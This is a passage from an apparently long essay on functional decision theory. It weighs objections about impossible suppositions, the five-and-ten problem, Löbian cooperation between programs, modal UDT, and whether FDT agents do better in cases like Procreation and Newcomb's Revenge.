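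### Avoiding the impossible supposition

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she decided with a different function, which is at least possible. But the predictor predicted the output of the function she actually uses. If she imagines changing only her own function, the prediction stays the same and she two-boxes. To make the prediction change too, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function treats it as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

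Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, doesn't see why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who two-boxes, and such people could exist. This works well if the predictor studied the agent herself, because a good predictor would have noticed if she had been different. It works less well in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because if one twin had been different, the other would presumably have stayed the same. An agent who supposes this loses her reason to cooperate.

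Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also considers only possible changes. He asks which decision theory a policy-maker should promote, for example through education, and treats the theory people follow as an ordinary cause of the forecast. Let Δ be how much likelier a forecast of two-boxing would be if people followed CDT than if they followed EDT. Assume that people's beliefs about the relevant probabilities are correct and that EDT agents one-box. Promoting CDT then makes people richer on average if

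```
Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001
```

An FDT agent switches between one-boxing and two-boxing at this same threshold. But, as with precommitment, a CDT agent can accept this result and still take both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operator called `true`, which would update an agent's probabilities to fit a supposed mathematical claim. For example, it could tell her how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture, another unproved claim about prime numbers, were false. They say it isn't clear how to define this operator, so they instead give the agent a graph that shows how changing a logical variable affects everything else, and apply Pearl's do operator to it. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, an arrow leads from her function's output to the forecast, but none leads to the rest of arithmetic, so the rest of arithmetic stays the same when the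 output changes.

The formula gives definite answers once someone has drawn the graph. But a two-boxer and a one-boxer disagree about whether the graph should include the arrow to the forecast, and the formula can't settle that.

### Round squares and incoherent probabilities

Schwarz points out that mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction. They suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. But they accept anything that follows from the supposition, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. An FDT agent who reasoned like this would conclude that if her function output "two-box", box B would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars and a round square.

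Some logics avoid this result. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, begin with two claims about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. On the standard account of such conditionals, both are true. Huang and Wen add impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, and evaluate a conditional like this:

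```
"If φ, then ψ" is true at world w when f(w, φ) ⊆ [ψ]
```

The function f selects the worlds to consider when someone at w supposes φ, and [ψ] is the set of worlds where ψ is true. The conditional is true if ψ holds in every selected world. Huang and Wen prove that their system is sound and complete, so its rules derive exactly the valid inferences. They also prove that it is decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is valid.

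So one can reason about impossible suppositions without accepting every conclusion. But f is part of the model, and the logic doesn't determine which impossible worlds f should select. Someone who wants to know whether box B would be full still has to decide which worlds those are, much as Yudkowsky and Soares have to decide where to draw the arrows.

Schwarz also worries that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. Suppose she is certain of the basic rules of arithmetic, and these rules entail that her function outputs "one-box". By the laws of probability, she must give "one-box" a probability of 1. But when she supposes that the function outputs "two-box", she gives that a probability of 1 as well, so the probabilities of two incompatible outputs add up to 2. She could avoid this by doubting the rules of arithmetic, but Schwarz says that if she is no longer sure whether 0 = 1, there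 is no telling what follows.

It is also unclear whether a different output for one problem would change the function's outputs for others. Suppose the function outputs B for one problem and B′ for another. If it had output A for the first, it might not have output B′ for the second. FDT could then recommend A in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second.

This can change the verdict in Bomb. In the version where the simulated agent saw no bomb, an FDT agent who sees one takes Right, because her response to a bomb doesn't affect what she would do if Left were empty. But suppose she thinks her two responses must change together. Then if her function output "Right" for a bomb, it would also output "Right" for an empty box, and the predictor would almost certainly plant a bomb. She would therefore take Left and burn, because taking Left in both cases costs almost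 nothing on average, while taking Right in both costs $100.

#### Does Joyce's theorem apply to FDT?

A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the representation theorem James Joyce proved in 1999 covers FDT as well as CDT. Joyce left open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act, and they say that FDT differs from CDT only in how it answers that question.

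Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies to FDT. Joyce's first condition requires the agent's probabilities to remain coherent when an act is supposed, and his second requires the act to occur under that supposition. FDT arguably violates the first for the reason just given. It violates the second in the blackmail case, because if the victim's function outputs "refuse", the blackmailer probably doesn't threaten him, so he probably never refuses.

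A defender could meet the second condition by applying the theorem to policies instead of acts, since the policy "refuse if threatened" is in force whether or not a threat arrives. But this doesn't make the probabilities coherent, so the claim that the theorem carries over is still unproved. Schwarz doesn't think a new theory needs a representation theorem, and objects mainly because Yudkowsky and Soares say they have one.

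### Reasoning about unproved mathematics

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only has to ask how a particular forecast would change if her function had a different output, which is easier than reasoning about every impossible supposition. People often think sensibly about how others predict them.

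But the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect an FDT agent to be almost certain that she one-boxes. Their comparison is most helpful if she hasn't worked out her decision yet.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes this kind of uncertainty precise by assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities work like prices in a market where traders bet on the claims, and they are set so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Demski offers logical induction as a reply to Schwarz's worry about coherence. An agent's probabilities can be sensible even if she is sure of some facts without being sure of everything they entail.

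Demski admits that this doesn't yet provide the suppositions FDT needs. Logical induction can assign a probability to a forecast of two-boxing, given that the agent's function outputs "two-box". Conditioning in this way is closer to how an EDT agent reasons, although it gives FDT's answers in some problems. The conditional probability also becomes unreliable once the agent proves that she will one-box, since the probability of the alternative then falls towards zero. Yudkowsky and Soares criticised EDT for a similar failure.

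### Does CDT need impossible suppositions too?

Another reply is that CDT has the same problem. When a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor says that one-boxing would have left her with nothing, Yudkowsky and Soares object that she is imagining a perfect predictor making a mistake. In their view, she imagines changing her physical act while her decision function's output stays fixed, which is impossible.

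Schwarz denies that CDT agents do this. When a CDT agent imagines one-boxing, she imagines that her decision function outputs "one-box", but she holds the forecast fixed because her act doesn't cause it. On this view, she supposes that she runs a slightly different function from the one the predictor examined. That supposition contradicts the claim that the predictor is always right about her, but it is logically possible.

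Demski once argued that CDT also has to suppose different mathematics, because it supposes different physical events and physics is mathematics. A commenter answered that we can take the equations for a physical system and ask what follows if its state suddenly changes. The change may break a physical law, but the question has a definite answer. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. CDT takes its graph as given too, but that graph doesn't have to represent a change in arithmetic.

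In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that CDT can handle even nearly perfect predictors. He thinks only a simulation of people's thoughts could be that accurate. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated person would be conscious and couldn't tell she was simulated. Under CDT, she should then one-box, as in the calculation by Cooper and colleagues. If the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, she may do best by choosing at random. Neal recommends two-boxing when the predictor relies on statistical patterns instead.

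If Neal is right, one-boxing doesn't require impossible suppositions. But his approach doesn't reproduce all of FDT's advice. He thinks the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, as CDT implies.

### Taking $5 over $10

Formal agents can go wrong in much simpler problems. In the five-and-ten problem, a program has to choose between $5 and $10. It knows its own source code and reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it receives. Suppose it follows this rule:

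```
Search for a proof that (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).
If there is one, take $5. Otherwise, take $10.
```

It might seem that no such proof could exist, since taking $10 pays $10. But in ordinary formal logic, a statement of the form "X → Y" is true whenever X is false. If the program takes $5, then "A = 10 → U = 0" is true just because A isn't 10. The program ends up taking $5 for the following reason:

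1. Suppose PA proves the sentence. The program then finds the proof and takes $5.
2. The first half of the sentence is true because the program receives $5, and the second half is true because the program doesn't take $10.
3. So if PA proves the sentence, the sentence is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, since it can reason about the program's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if PA proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", PA also proves the sentence.
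5. The proof therefore exists, and the program finds it and takes $5.

A commenter in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* notes that this differs from the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. PA hasn't contradicted itself, and the sentence it proves is true, but that sentence doesn't describe what would happen if the program took $10. The program's choice also depends on the order of its search. A program that looked first for a proof that $5 pays nothing and $10 pays $10 would take $10, but for an equally bad reason.

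One remedy is to choose the act with the best payoff that the program can prove. A commenter in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* favours this rule:

```
A = argmax_a max_u □(A = a → U ≥ u)
```

The box means "it is provable that". For each act, the program finds the highest payoff it can prove the act guarantees, then takes the act with the highest one. It can easily prove that taking $10 pays $10, so it takes $10. PA then can't prove the false guarantee for $10, provided that PA proves only truths.

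Another remedy is the chicken rule, which tells a program to take an act immediately if it proves that it won't. Suppose PA proved both that taking $10 pays $10 and that taking $10 pays nothing. PA would then also prove that the program doesn't take $10, so the chicken rule would make the program take it, and PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, there can't be a misleading proof that taking $10 pays nothing.

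Other proposals give up something FDT needs. One hides the program's source code from its proof system. This stops the program from reasoning about its own choice, but a commenter notes that it also separates the decision process from the rest of the world. In Newcomb's problem, the program then couldn't prove that the predictor's simulation matched its choice unless someone told it so.

In *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the program builds a modified copy of itself for each act, which automatically takes that act when it reaches the decision. The program then chooses the act whose copy it can prove does best. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that this prevents a choice from looking wise just because a wise agent made it. But one commenter objects that supposing an act in this way is basically the intervention used in CDT. If Newcomb's predictor examined the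 original program, changing a copy doesn't change the prediction, so the program two-boxes.

Garrabrant conjectured informally that proof length could identify the right conditionals, since misleading ones might take longer to prove. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that would take a certain act if a formal system were inconsistent, because its search for a proof would then trivially succeed. The act would pay nothing in that case. Garrabrant's test implies that the act would pay nothing if the agent took it, although this payoff seems to reflect the system's inconsistency more than the act.

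#### Programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem can also lead programs to a good result. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a program called FairBot that plays the prisoner's dilemma against another program whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. When two copies of FairBot meet, a proof that they both cooperate would lead each copy to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and they do cooperate.

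*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and time. If FairBot searches only for proofs up to a certain length, two copies of it still cooperate as long as the limit is high enough. For the same reason, limiting the search probably wouldn't fix the five-and-ten program.

Critch assumed that a proof system can verify one of its own proofs in a length proportional to that of the original. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a weaker polynomial bound and shows that it can replace this assumption. According to *Math for AI safety*, researchers have formalised results of this kind in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and built a pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs automatically.

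These results show that two programs' choices can be linked even if neither causes the other, and that the programs can prove this without using a graph. But FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares cooperating with defecting, so it doesn't need to compute what would happen if it defected. The results therefore don't show how an FDT agent can work out what would be true if its algorithm gave a different answer.

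### An agent who can compute the forecast

In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent's extra computing power seems to leave it poorer. Gary Drescher described the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev gave a formal model of it in 2011. The agent has more computing power than Newcomb's predictor, so it can work out the forecast before it chooses. It then treats the forecast as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent's whole computation, but it can follow this simple reasoning, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

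The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. They use Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true. In both versions, the agent looks for a proof that one of its acts pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It takes the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do.

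| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts the predictor | All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to length N | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates the predictor | ZFC proofs up to length N | All proofs in PA | $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that any forecast proved in PA is correct. It can also prove that its own search ends after a limited number of steps, so PA can prove what the search does. The agent can therefore prove that it one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes. If N is large enough, the agent proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It can't prove that any act pays $1,001,000, so it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

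When the agent uses PA, it can follow the predictor's limited search step by step and find out whether box B is full. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and doesn't prove that any act pays more. The agent two-boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof that the agent two-boxes, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

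A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing may be right in this second version. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the forecast will be accurate. But the commenter finds it worrying that PA proves one-boxing would pay nothing and doesn't prove that it would pay $1,000,000.

An FDT agent with the right graph would one-box. The formal agent has no such graph and can only use the conditionals it can prove. It might do better if it chose a policy before calculating the forecast, but then it would have to decide which mathematical facts to set aside. The same difficulty arose when Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

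### What modal UDT settles

Demski's best example of a well-defined theory in the spirit of FDT is modal UDT. Its agents choose by looking for proofs of what their acts would bring about, much like the agents in the two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. Modal logic is the logic of possibility and necessity. In modal UDT, "necessary" means "provable", so an act counts as possible if the formal system can't prove that the agent won't take it. A deterministic program can therefore have several possible acts, even though it will take only one.

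Modal UDT gives precise answers without requiring anyone to imagine different arithmetic. It avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem by searching for the best provable payoff, and an agent with strong enough axioms can one-box for a good reason. A critic who says that nobody can make sense of a deterministic agent's alternatives has to explain what is wrong with this account.

Modal UDT still doesn't determine what would happen after every possible act. If the agent finds no relevant proof, it needs a default choice, such as taking both boxes. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent finds a proof that leads it to the worse result. In its basic form, modal UDT also assumes that the agent can always tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do. And because it relies on provable payoffs, it can't directly handle a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Demski calls modal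 UDT a toy model, and says such models lend some support to the idea that FDT can be made precise.

### Is FDT too vague to give advice?

Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT gives almost no recommendations, because a predictor will rarely run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm. Suppose the agent's algorithm outputs "one-box" and the predictor runs a merely similar one. Evaluating two-boxing under FDT then requires knowing what the similar algorithm would output in the impossible world where the agent's algorithm outputs "two-box". Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about this, and that FDT therefore can't answer even Newcomb's problem unless the simulation is exact. He raises the same question about his brother and about two successive versions of an AI model.

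One response is to use conditional probabilities, as Demski does with logical induction, so that the agent asks how likely the other algorithm is to output "two-box" given that hers does. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. Suppose a predictor looks only for a gene that correlates with two-boxing. Learning that her algorithm outputs "one-box" is still good news for the agent, so on this version she should one-box. By the same reasoning, she shouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT is supposed to give the opposite advice in both cases.

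The agent could count only evidence about other algorithms, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog then imagines an algorithm that checks whether she has a lesion. If it finds one, it damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Not smoking would now be evidence that the algorithm hadn't damaged her health, so she would again abstain.

A defender can say that the lesion-checking algorithm is nothing like the agent's decision function, but she then needs a measure of similarity that doesn't reduce to correlation. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there is one. Armstrong's test, which compares two processes on many inputs, is a start, but it had trouble distinguishing a gene from yesterday's forecast. The objection is therefore serious for imperfect predictors, and we are unlikely to meet any other kind.

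This objection has less force against the best-known thought experiments. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's function, then on any reasonable account of the dependence, the copy's output changes with hers. Bomb* specifies how accurately the predictor forecasts the agent's response to a bomb, so she can compare the average results of her policies without imagining that arithmetic were different. Demski makes a similar point about Bomb. A critic therefore can't easily maintain both that FDT gives no advice in such a case and that its advice there is terrible. Bentham's Bulldog partly avoids this problem by criticising the judgments that FDT "supposedly gives".

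Demski concedes that the difficulty would look damning if another theory could avoid it. He thinks EDT faces it too, since an EDT agent may be able to prove what she will do and then can't condition on doing anything else. He also suggests that these dependences might be subjective, like the prior probabilities an agent starts with. He admits that the extra freedom is a drawback. If nothing settles which graph is correct, a two-boxer could draw one with no arrow from her function to the forecast, follow FDT, and take both boxes.

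## Do functional decision theorists really do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to draw the graph that FDT uses, but their main argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility. They know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival. Critics dispute both how they measure performance and what they mean by "fair".

### Four ways to keep score

Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by the utility an agent would get on average if she faced a problem repeatedly. That is one of at least four ways to compare agents:

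- the payoff in the situation as it stands, among agents who see the same things
- the average over everyone who enters the problem
- lifetime utility, the total from all the problems an agent meets
- ex ante value, the expected utility of her policy before she sees anything

With transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, the winner depends on the measure:

| Measure | FDT agent | CDT agent |
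|---|---|---|
| Payoff on seeing both boxes full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Payoff on seeing box B empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over everyone who enters | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Ex ante value, if the forecast depends on her policy | $990,010 | $11,000 |

The last two rows can favor different choices, as they do when the predictor only checks for a gene. People who leave the $1,000 are still richer on average, but taking both boxes has the higher ex ante value, because adopting a policy doesn't change anyone's genes. So when Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents do better, they have to mean something like ex ante value, which is also the standard Demski sets for UDT.

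Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. CDT agents usually do better on that test because they take the larger payoff available in each situation. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

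Lifetime utility isn't in the table because it depends on which problems a person meets. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulates a population in which followers of FDT compete directly with followers of other theories, and argues that FDT's advantage is robust. But a simulation can only measure success in the games its designer includes, and a designer could include someone who seeks out FDT agents and offers them only bad options.

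### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no decision theory can do best in every case. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its advice is terrible, but a mind reader could make its followers rich by paying them and nobody else. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT, and adds that in the actual world, philosophers would think him silly if he believed it. A commenter replies that someone could invent a case like this against any theory. These examples show that following FDT doesn't always leave an agent better off, which Yudkowsky and Soares already accept.

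Functional decision theorists claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. The condition about beliefs is easy to justify. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* imagines telling an agent that A pays $10 and B pays nothing, when the truth is the reverse. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT would all choose A, and only a "bad decision theory" that does the opposite of CDT would get the $10.

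Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem meets the other condition too, because the predictor ignores how anyone reaches a decision. An agent that picks whichever option comes first alphabetically would choose "both" over "one" and find box B just as empty as a CDT agent does.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that causes trouble for their definition of a fair problem. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose each player presses one of two buttons and gets $100 if the copy presses the other one. An FDT agent with the same information as the copy always presses the same button and gets nothing, while a CDT agent may press the other. The payoff depends only on which button a player presses, so the game seems to meet the definition, yet they consider it unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare her result with that of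 a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent, but they don't know a principled, general way to convert one game into the other.

Garrabrant describes a more even-handed game in a comment on *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014). Omega simulates whoever is playing and puts a dollar in the box he predicts she won't pick. Every deterministic player loses, whatever decision theory she follows. Replacing "a copy of an FDT agent" with "a copy of the player" removes the bias, at least in a game this simple.

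#### Whose kind of dependence?

Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem begs the question, because the theories disagree about what an outcome depends on. Defenders of EDT can say that the relevant dependence is evidential. In that case, a predictor who reads genes also poses a fair problem, since one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full. EDT agents one-box in this problem and FDT agents two-box, so EDT does better by this standard.

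Defenders of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the agent's payoff depends partly on the contents of the closed box, which she can't control. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds that the predictor punishes people for choosing the act with the most useful effects, which is what CDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the predictor punishes anyone who two-boxes, whatever their reason. But a CDT agent can't avoid the punishment without giving up CDT.

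Sjölander proves a result that a defender of CDT could use to define fairness precisely. He assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the relevant probabilities and that the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts. Under these assumptions, average utility is at least as high when everyone follows CDT as when everyone follows any theory that leads them all to choose the same act. Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because an agent's theory also affects the forecast. If we call a problem fair only when it meets both assumptions, FDT can't beat CDT on average in any fair problem where it leads everyone to choose the same act.

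#### Three pilots

One of Schwarz's readers suggested an example without a predictor, based on aircraft that carry three identical autopilots. Schwarz turns it into a case about three human pilots whose plane follows the majority's vote. The pilots all know that they reach their conclusions from the same data. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray has affected one of them, in which case diverting the plane would be better than continuing.

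A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree with each other, and they disagree only if something has gone wrong with one of them. CDT therefore seems to tell her to vote to divert. If all three reason this way, the plane diverts on every flight. An FDT agent supposes that all three votes change together, so she votes to continue, and the plane normally reaches its destination.

Schwarz agrees that, intuitively, the pilots should vote to continue, which EDT also recommends. He calls CDT's apparent verdict perplexing at first glance, and notes that this Newcomb-type problem would be relatively easy to set up. The case is better evidence for FDT than most of the thought experiments, because nobody in it rewards or punishes a way of thinking, but it doesn't favour FDT over EDT.

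### Did your father follow FDT?

Schwarz's Procreation case is meant to show that FDT agents do worse. An agent is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would much rather live miserably than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Schwarz gives no figures, but suppose that a happy life without children is worth 100 to her, a miserable life with them is worth 80, and never existing is worth 0. Let c be the chance that her father faced this choice and followed FDT. If her decision function outputs "have children", she exists and is miserable. If it outputs "don't", her father would probably not have had her either. The two outputs are therefore worth:

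```
have children:   80
don't:           100 × (1 − c)
```

FDT recommends having children whenever c is above 20%. A CDT agent knows that she already exists and that her decision can't affect her father's, so she has no children and gets 100. An EDT agent does the same, because she is certain that she exists and not having children gives her no evidence otherwise.

This result is worse for FDT than the one with transparent boxes, where CDT agents do better only among people who see a full box. In this case, an agent's own theory doesn't affect whether she is born, because her father follows FDT either way. A CDT agent is as likely to exist as an FDT agent, and she has a better life. Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. Even an engineer choosing a theory for the daughter before her birth should choose CDT.

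#### Why did the father have children?

Two of Schwarz's commenters argue that the case is impossible. If having children made the father miserable too, he needed a reason to have them. His reason may have been that his own father had faced the same choice, but then the grandfather needed a reason as well. The line must begin with someone whose existence didn't depend on such a choice. If that person had followed FDT, they would not have had children, so none of the descendants would exist.

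Schwarz answers that he never said the father definitely faced the same choice. The agent only has reason to believe that the father did, and even an uncertain belief is enough to make FDT recommend having children.

A family history can also make her belief accurate. Suppose the first ancestor enjoyed having children, and the next hundred generations, one child in each, faced the choice without knowing how many generations had faced it before them. Only the first of these hundred descendants had a father who didn't face the choice. Each can therefore put c at 99% and have a child, as FDT recommends, and the regress stops without a contradiction.

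#### Does the case punish a theory?

Heighn accepts that CDT agents do better in Procreation, but argues that the case punishes people for following FDT rather than for what they decide. Another commenter says the two kinds of agent have different options, since a CDT agent chooses between a happy life and a miserable one, while an FDT agent chooses between a miserable life and none.

Heighn reverses the case so that the father followed CDT, and claims that FDT agents then live happily while CDT agents don't exist. This claim fails because a father who follows CDT decides against children, whatever theory his child would have followed. If he faced the choice, neither kind of agent exists, and if he didn't, both kinds live happily without children.

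Heighn's revised case, Procreation*, is more successful. The agent's father may have faced the same choice, and he followed whatever theory she follows. This is the same change that made the button game even-handed. If the chance that he faced the choice is 90%, the expected values are:

| | FDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Procreation: the father follows FDT | 80 | 100 |
| Procreation*: the father follows her theory | 80 | 10 |

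In Procreation*, a CDT agent has a 90% chance of never being born and a 10% chance of a happy life.

But the result again depends on how we measure performance. Everyone who faces the choice exists, and among those people CDT agents get 100 and FDT agents get 80, so CDT does better on average. FDT comes out ahead only if we include people who were never born, as ex ante value does.

The blogger omnizoid says in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that the FDT agents in the original Procreation could do better by following CDT. Heighn replies that following CDT isn't one of their options, since they are only choosing whether to have children. That is true, but an FDT agent can still decide not to have children, just as a CDT agent can decide to take one box. A defender of FDT who blames the CDT agent for taking both boxes can't excuse the FDT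 agent for having children on the grounds that she is stuck with her theory.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's 2018 post also mentions other cases where CDT agents do better. The clearest is in his *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He agrees that it makes sense to bind oneself to one-box before an expected prediction. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn goes further and suggests that people should bind themselves even if they don't know whether they will ever meet a predictor. Schwarz replies with a case called Newcomb's Revenge.

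In Newcomb's Revenge, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A demon has predicted what she would do in Newcomb's problem. He has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that she would two-box there, and nothing if he predicted that she would one-box. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so if the demon predicted correctly, people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,001,000 and people who would one-box get $1,000.

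Yudkowsky and Soares had already classed this sort of case as unfair, because it rewards an agent for her behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why it is any less fair than Newcomb's problem, since in both cases someone gives a million dollars to people with a certain disposition.

However, FDT agents respond to whatever the predictor rewards, while CDT agents take both boxes regardless. In a closer mirror image of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box if she expects the agent to two-box in that very problem. FDT agents then take both boxes and get $1,001,000, as CDT agents do. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* says more generally that FDT agents start two-boxing if someone designs a situation in which one-boxing is obviously a bad idea. To make FDT agents lose, the demon has to reward an act in one problem for what it shows about their behaviour in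 another.

#### What if both problems might occur?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that FDT agents lose in Newcomb's Revenge the way Schwarz describes only if the demon deceives the simulated agent into believing that she faces an ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agent knew that her choice was part of Newcomb's Revenge, she would two-box, as the real agent does, and the real agent would get $1,001,000.

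One commenter objects that simulating an agent who knows the demon's plan no longer helps much to predict what she would do in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, which is what the demon wants to find out. This seems right, but the agent doesn't need to know the plan for certain. Accurate beliefs about how often each problem occurs are enough.

Let w be the share of Newcomb problems among all the Newcomb and Revenge problems that she might meet, and suppose that the predictors are perfect. Being disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem is then better if

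```
1,000,000w + 1,000(1 − w) > 1,000w + 1,001,000(1 − w)
w > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000 ≈ 0.50025
```

An FDT agent who knows w and evaluates whole policies one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if w is above this threshold and two-boxes if it is below. She therefore does at least as well as a CDT agent on average, whichever problem is more common. The essayist gives a more extreme example in a comment. Newcomb's problem has stakes of $1 and $1,000, but a demon with $1 billion to give away might be watching how the agent handles it. If she cares equally about both problems, she two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

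This is a good defence of FDT, but it makes the theory's advice harder to apply. Whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem now depends on who else might reward or punish the choice, just as whether to pay in counterfactual mugging depended on whether another predictor might have rewarded people for refusing. If the agent underestimates how common demons like Schwarz's are, she can still do worse than a CDT agent.

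The essay tries to settle the matter by symmetry. For every Newcomb's Revenge there is a Newcomb's Apology, in which the box is full only for people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem, so FDT agents get $1,001,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. If the two cases are equally likely, they cancel out, and FDT keeps its advantage in Newcomb's problem itself. The essay makes a comparison with torture, since nobody gives up the rule against it just because people might secretly enjoy it in some bizarre universe.

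Giving these problems equal weight is an assumption, and Schwarz says we can't tell which of them we are more likely to face without knowing more about the world. One of his commenters thinks we do know more, because people often decide whether to trust someone by predicting what she will do, but hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz doubts that this makes Newcomb problems common, since most people care about integrity, reputation and each other as well as money. The commenter is probably right that trust is more common than revenge, but how much this favors FDT depends on how selfish people are.

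### Can a game tree make fairness precise?

Demski concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defined fairness rigorously, at least in a simple setting. He thinks this can be done using the single-player games he used to analyse Bomb, and cites a model by cousin_it. In this model, points in the game tree that the player can't tell apart form an information set, and she has to follow the same rule at all of them. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from the start of the game.

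A payoff in such a tree depends only on the path that the player's moves and chance produce. Demski concludes that the model can't represent an unfair problem, since the tree can't include a reward that depends on which theory the player follows.

The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor looks like this:

```
Simulated agent sees both boxes full
|
+-- leaves $1,000: box B is full, and the real agent sees both boxes full
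|       |
|       +-- leaves $1,000:  $1,000,000
|       +-- takes both:     $1,001,000
|
+-- takes both: box B is empty, and the real agent gets $1,000
```

The simulated agent and the real agent who sees two full boxes belong to the same information set. A player who always leaves the $1,000 gets $1,000,000, while one who always takes both boxes gets $1,000. So leaving the $1,000 is the best overall strategy.

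If we consider each node separately and hold fixed what happens at the other, the real agent does better by taking both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The simulated agent does better by leaving the $1,000, because this fills the box. The strategy that is best at every node would therefore be to leave the $1,000 in the simulation and take it in reality, but the player can't follow it because she can't tell the nodes apart. If she reasons as though she were certainly the real agent, she takes both boxes at both nodes and ends up with $1,000.

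Choosing at random doesn't help. cousin_it lets the player randomise separately at each node. If she leaves the $1,000 with probability q each time, her expected payoff is

```
1,000 + 1,000,000q − 1,000q²
```

which is highest when q is 1. Garrabrant questions whether separate randomising is always possible. If two identical copies of an agent win only by choosing differently, they win half the time if each can randomise independently, and never if they can't. The model's answer to some problems therefore depends on what sort of agent is playing.

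#### Who draws the tree?

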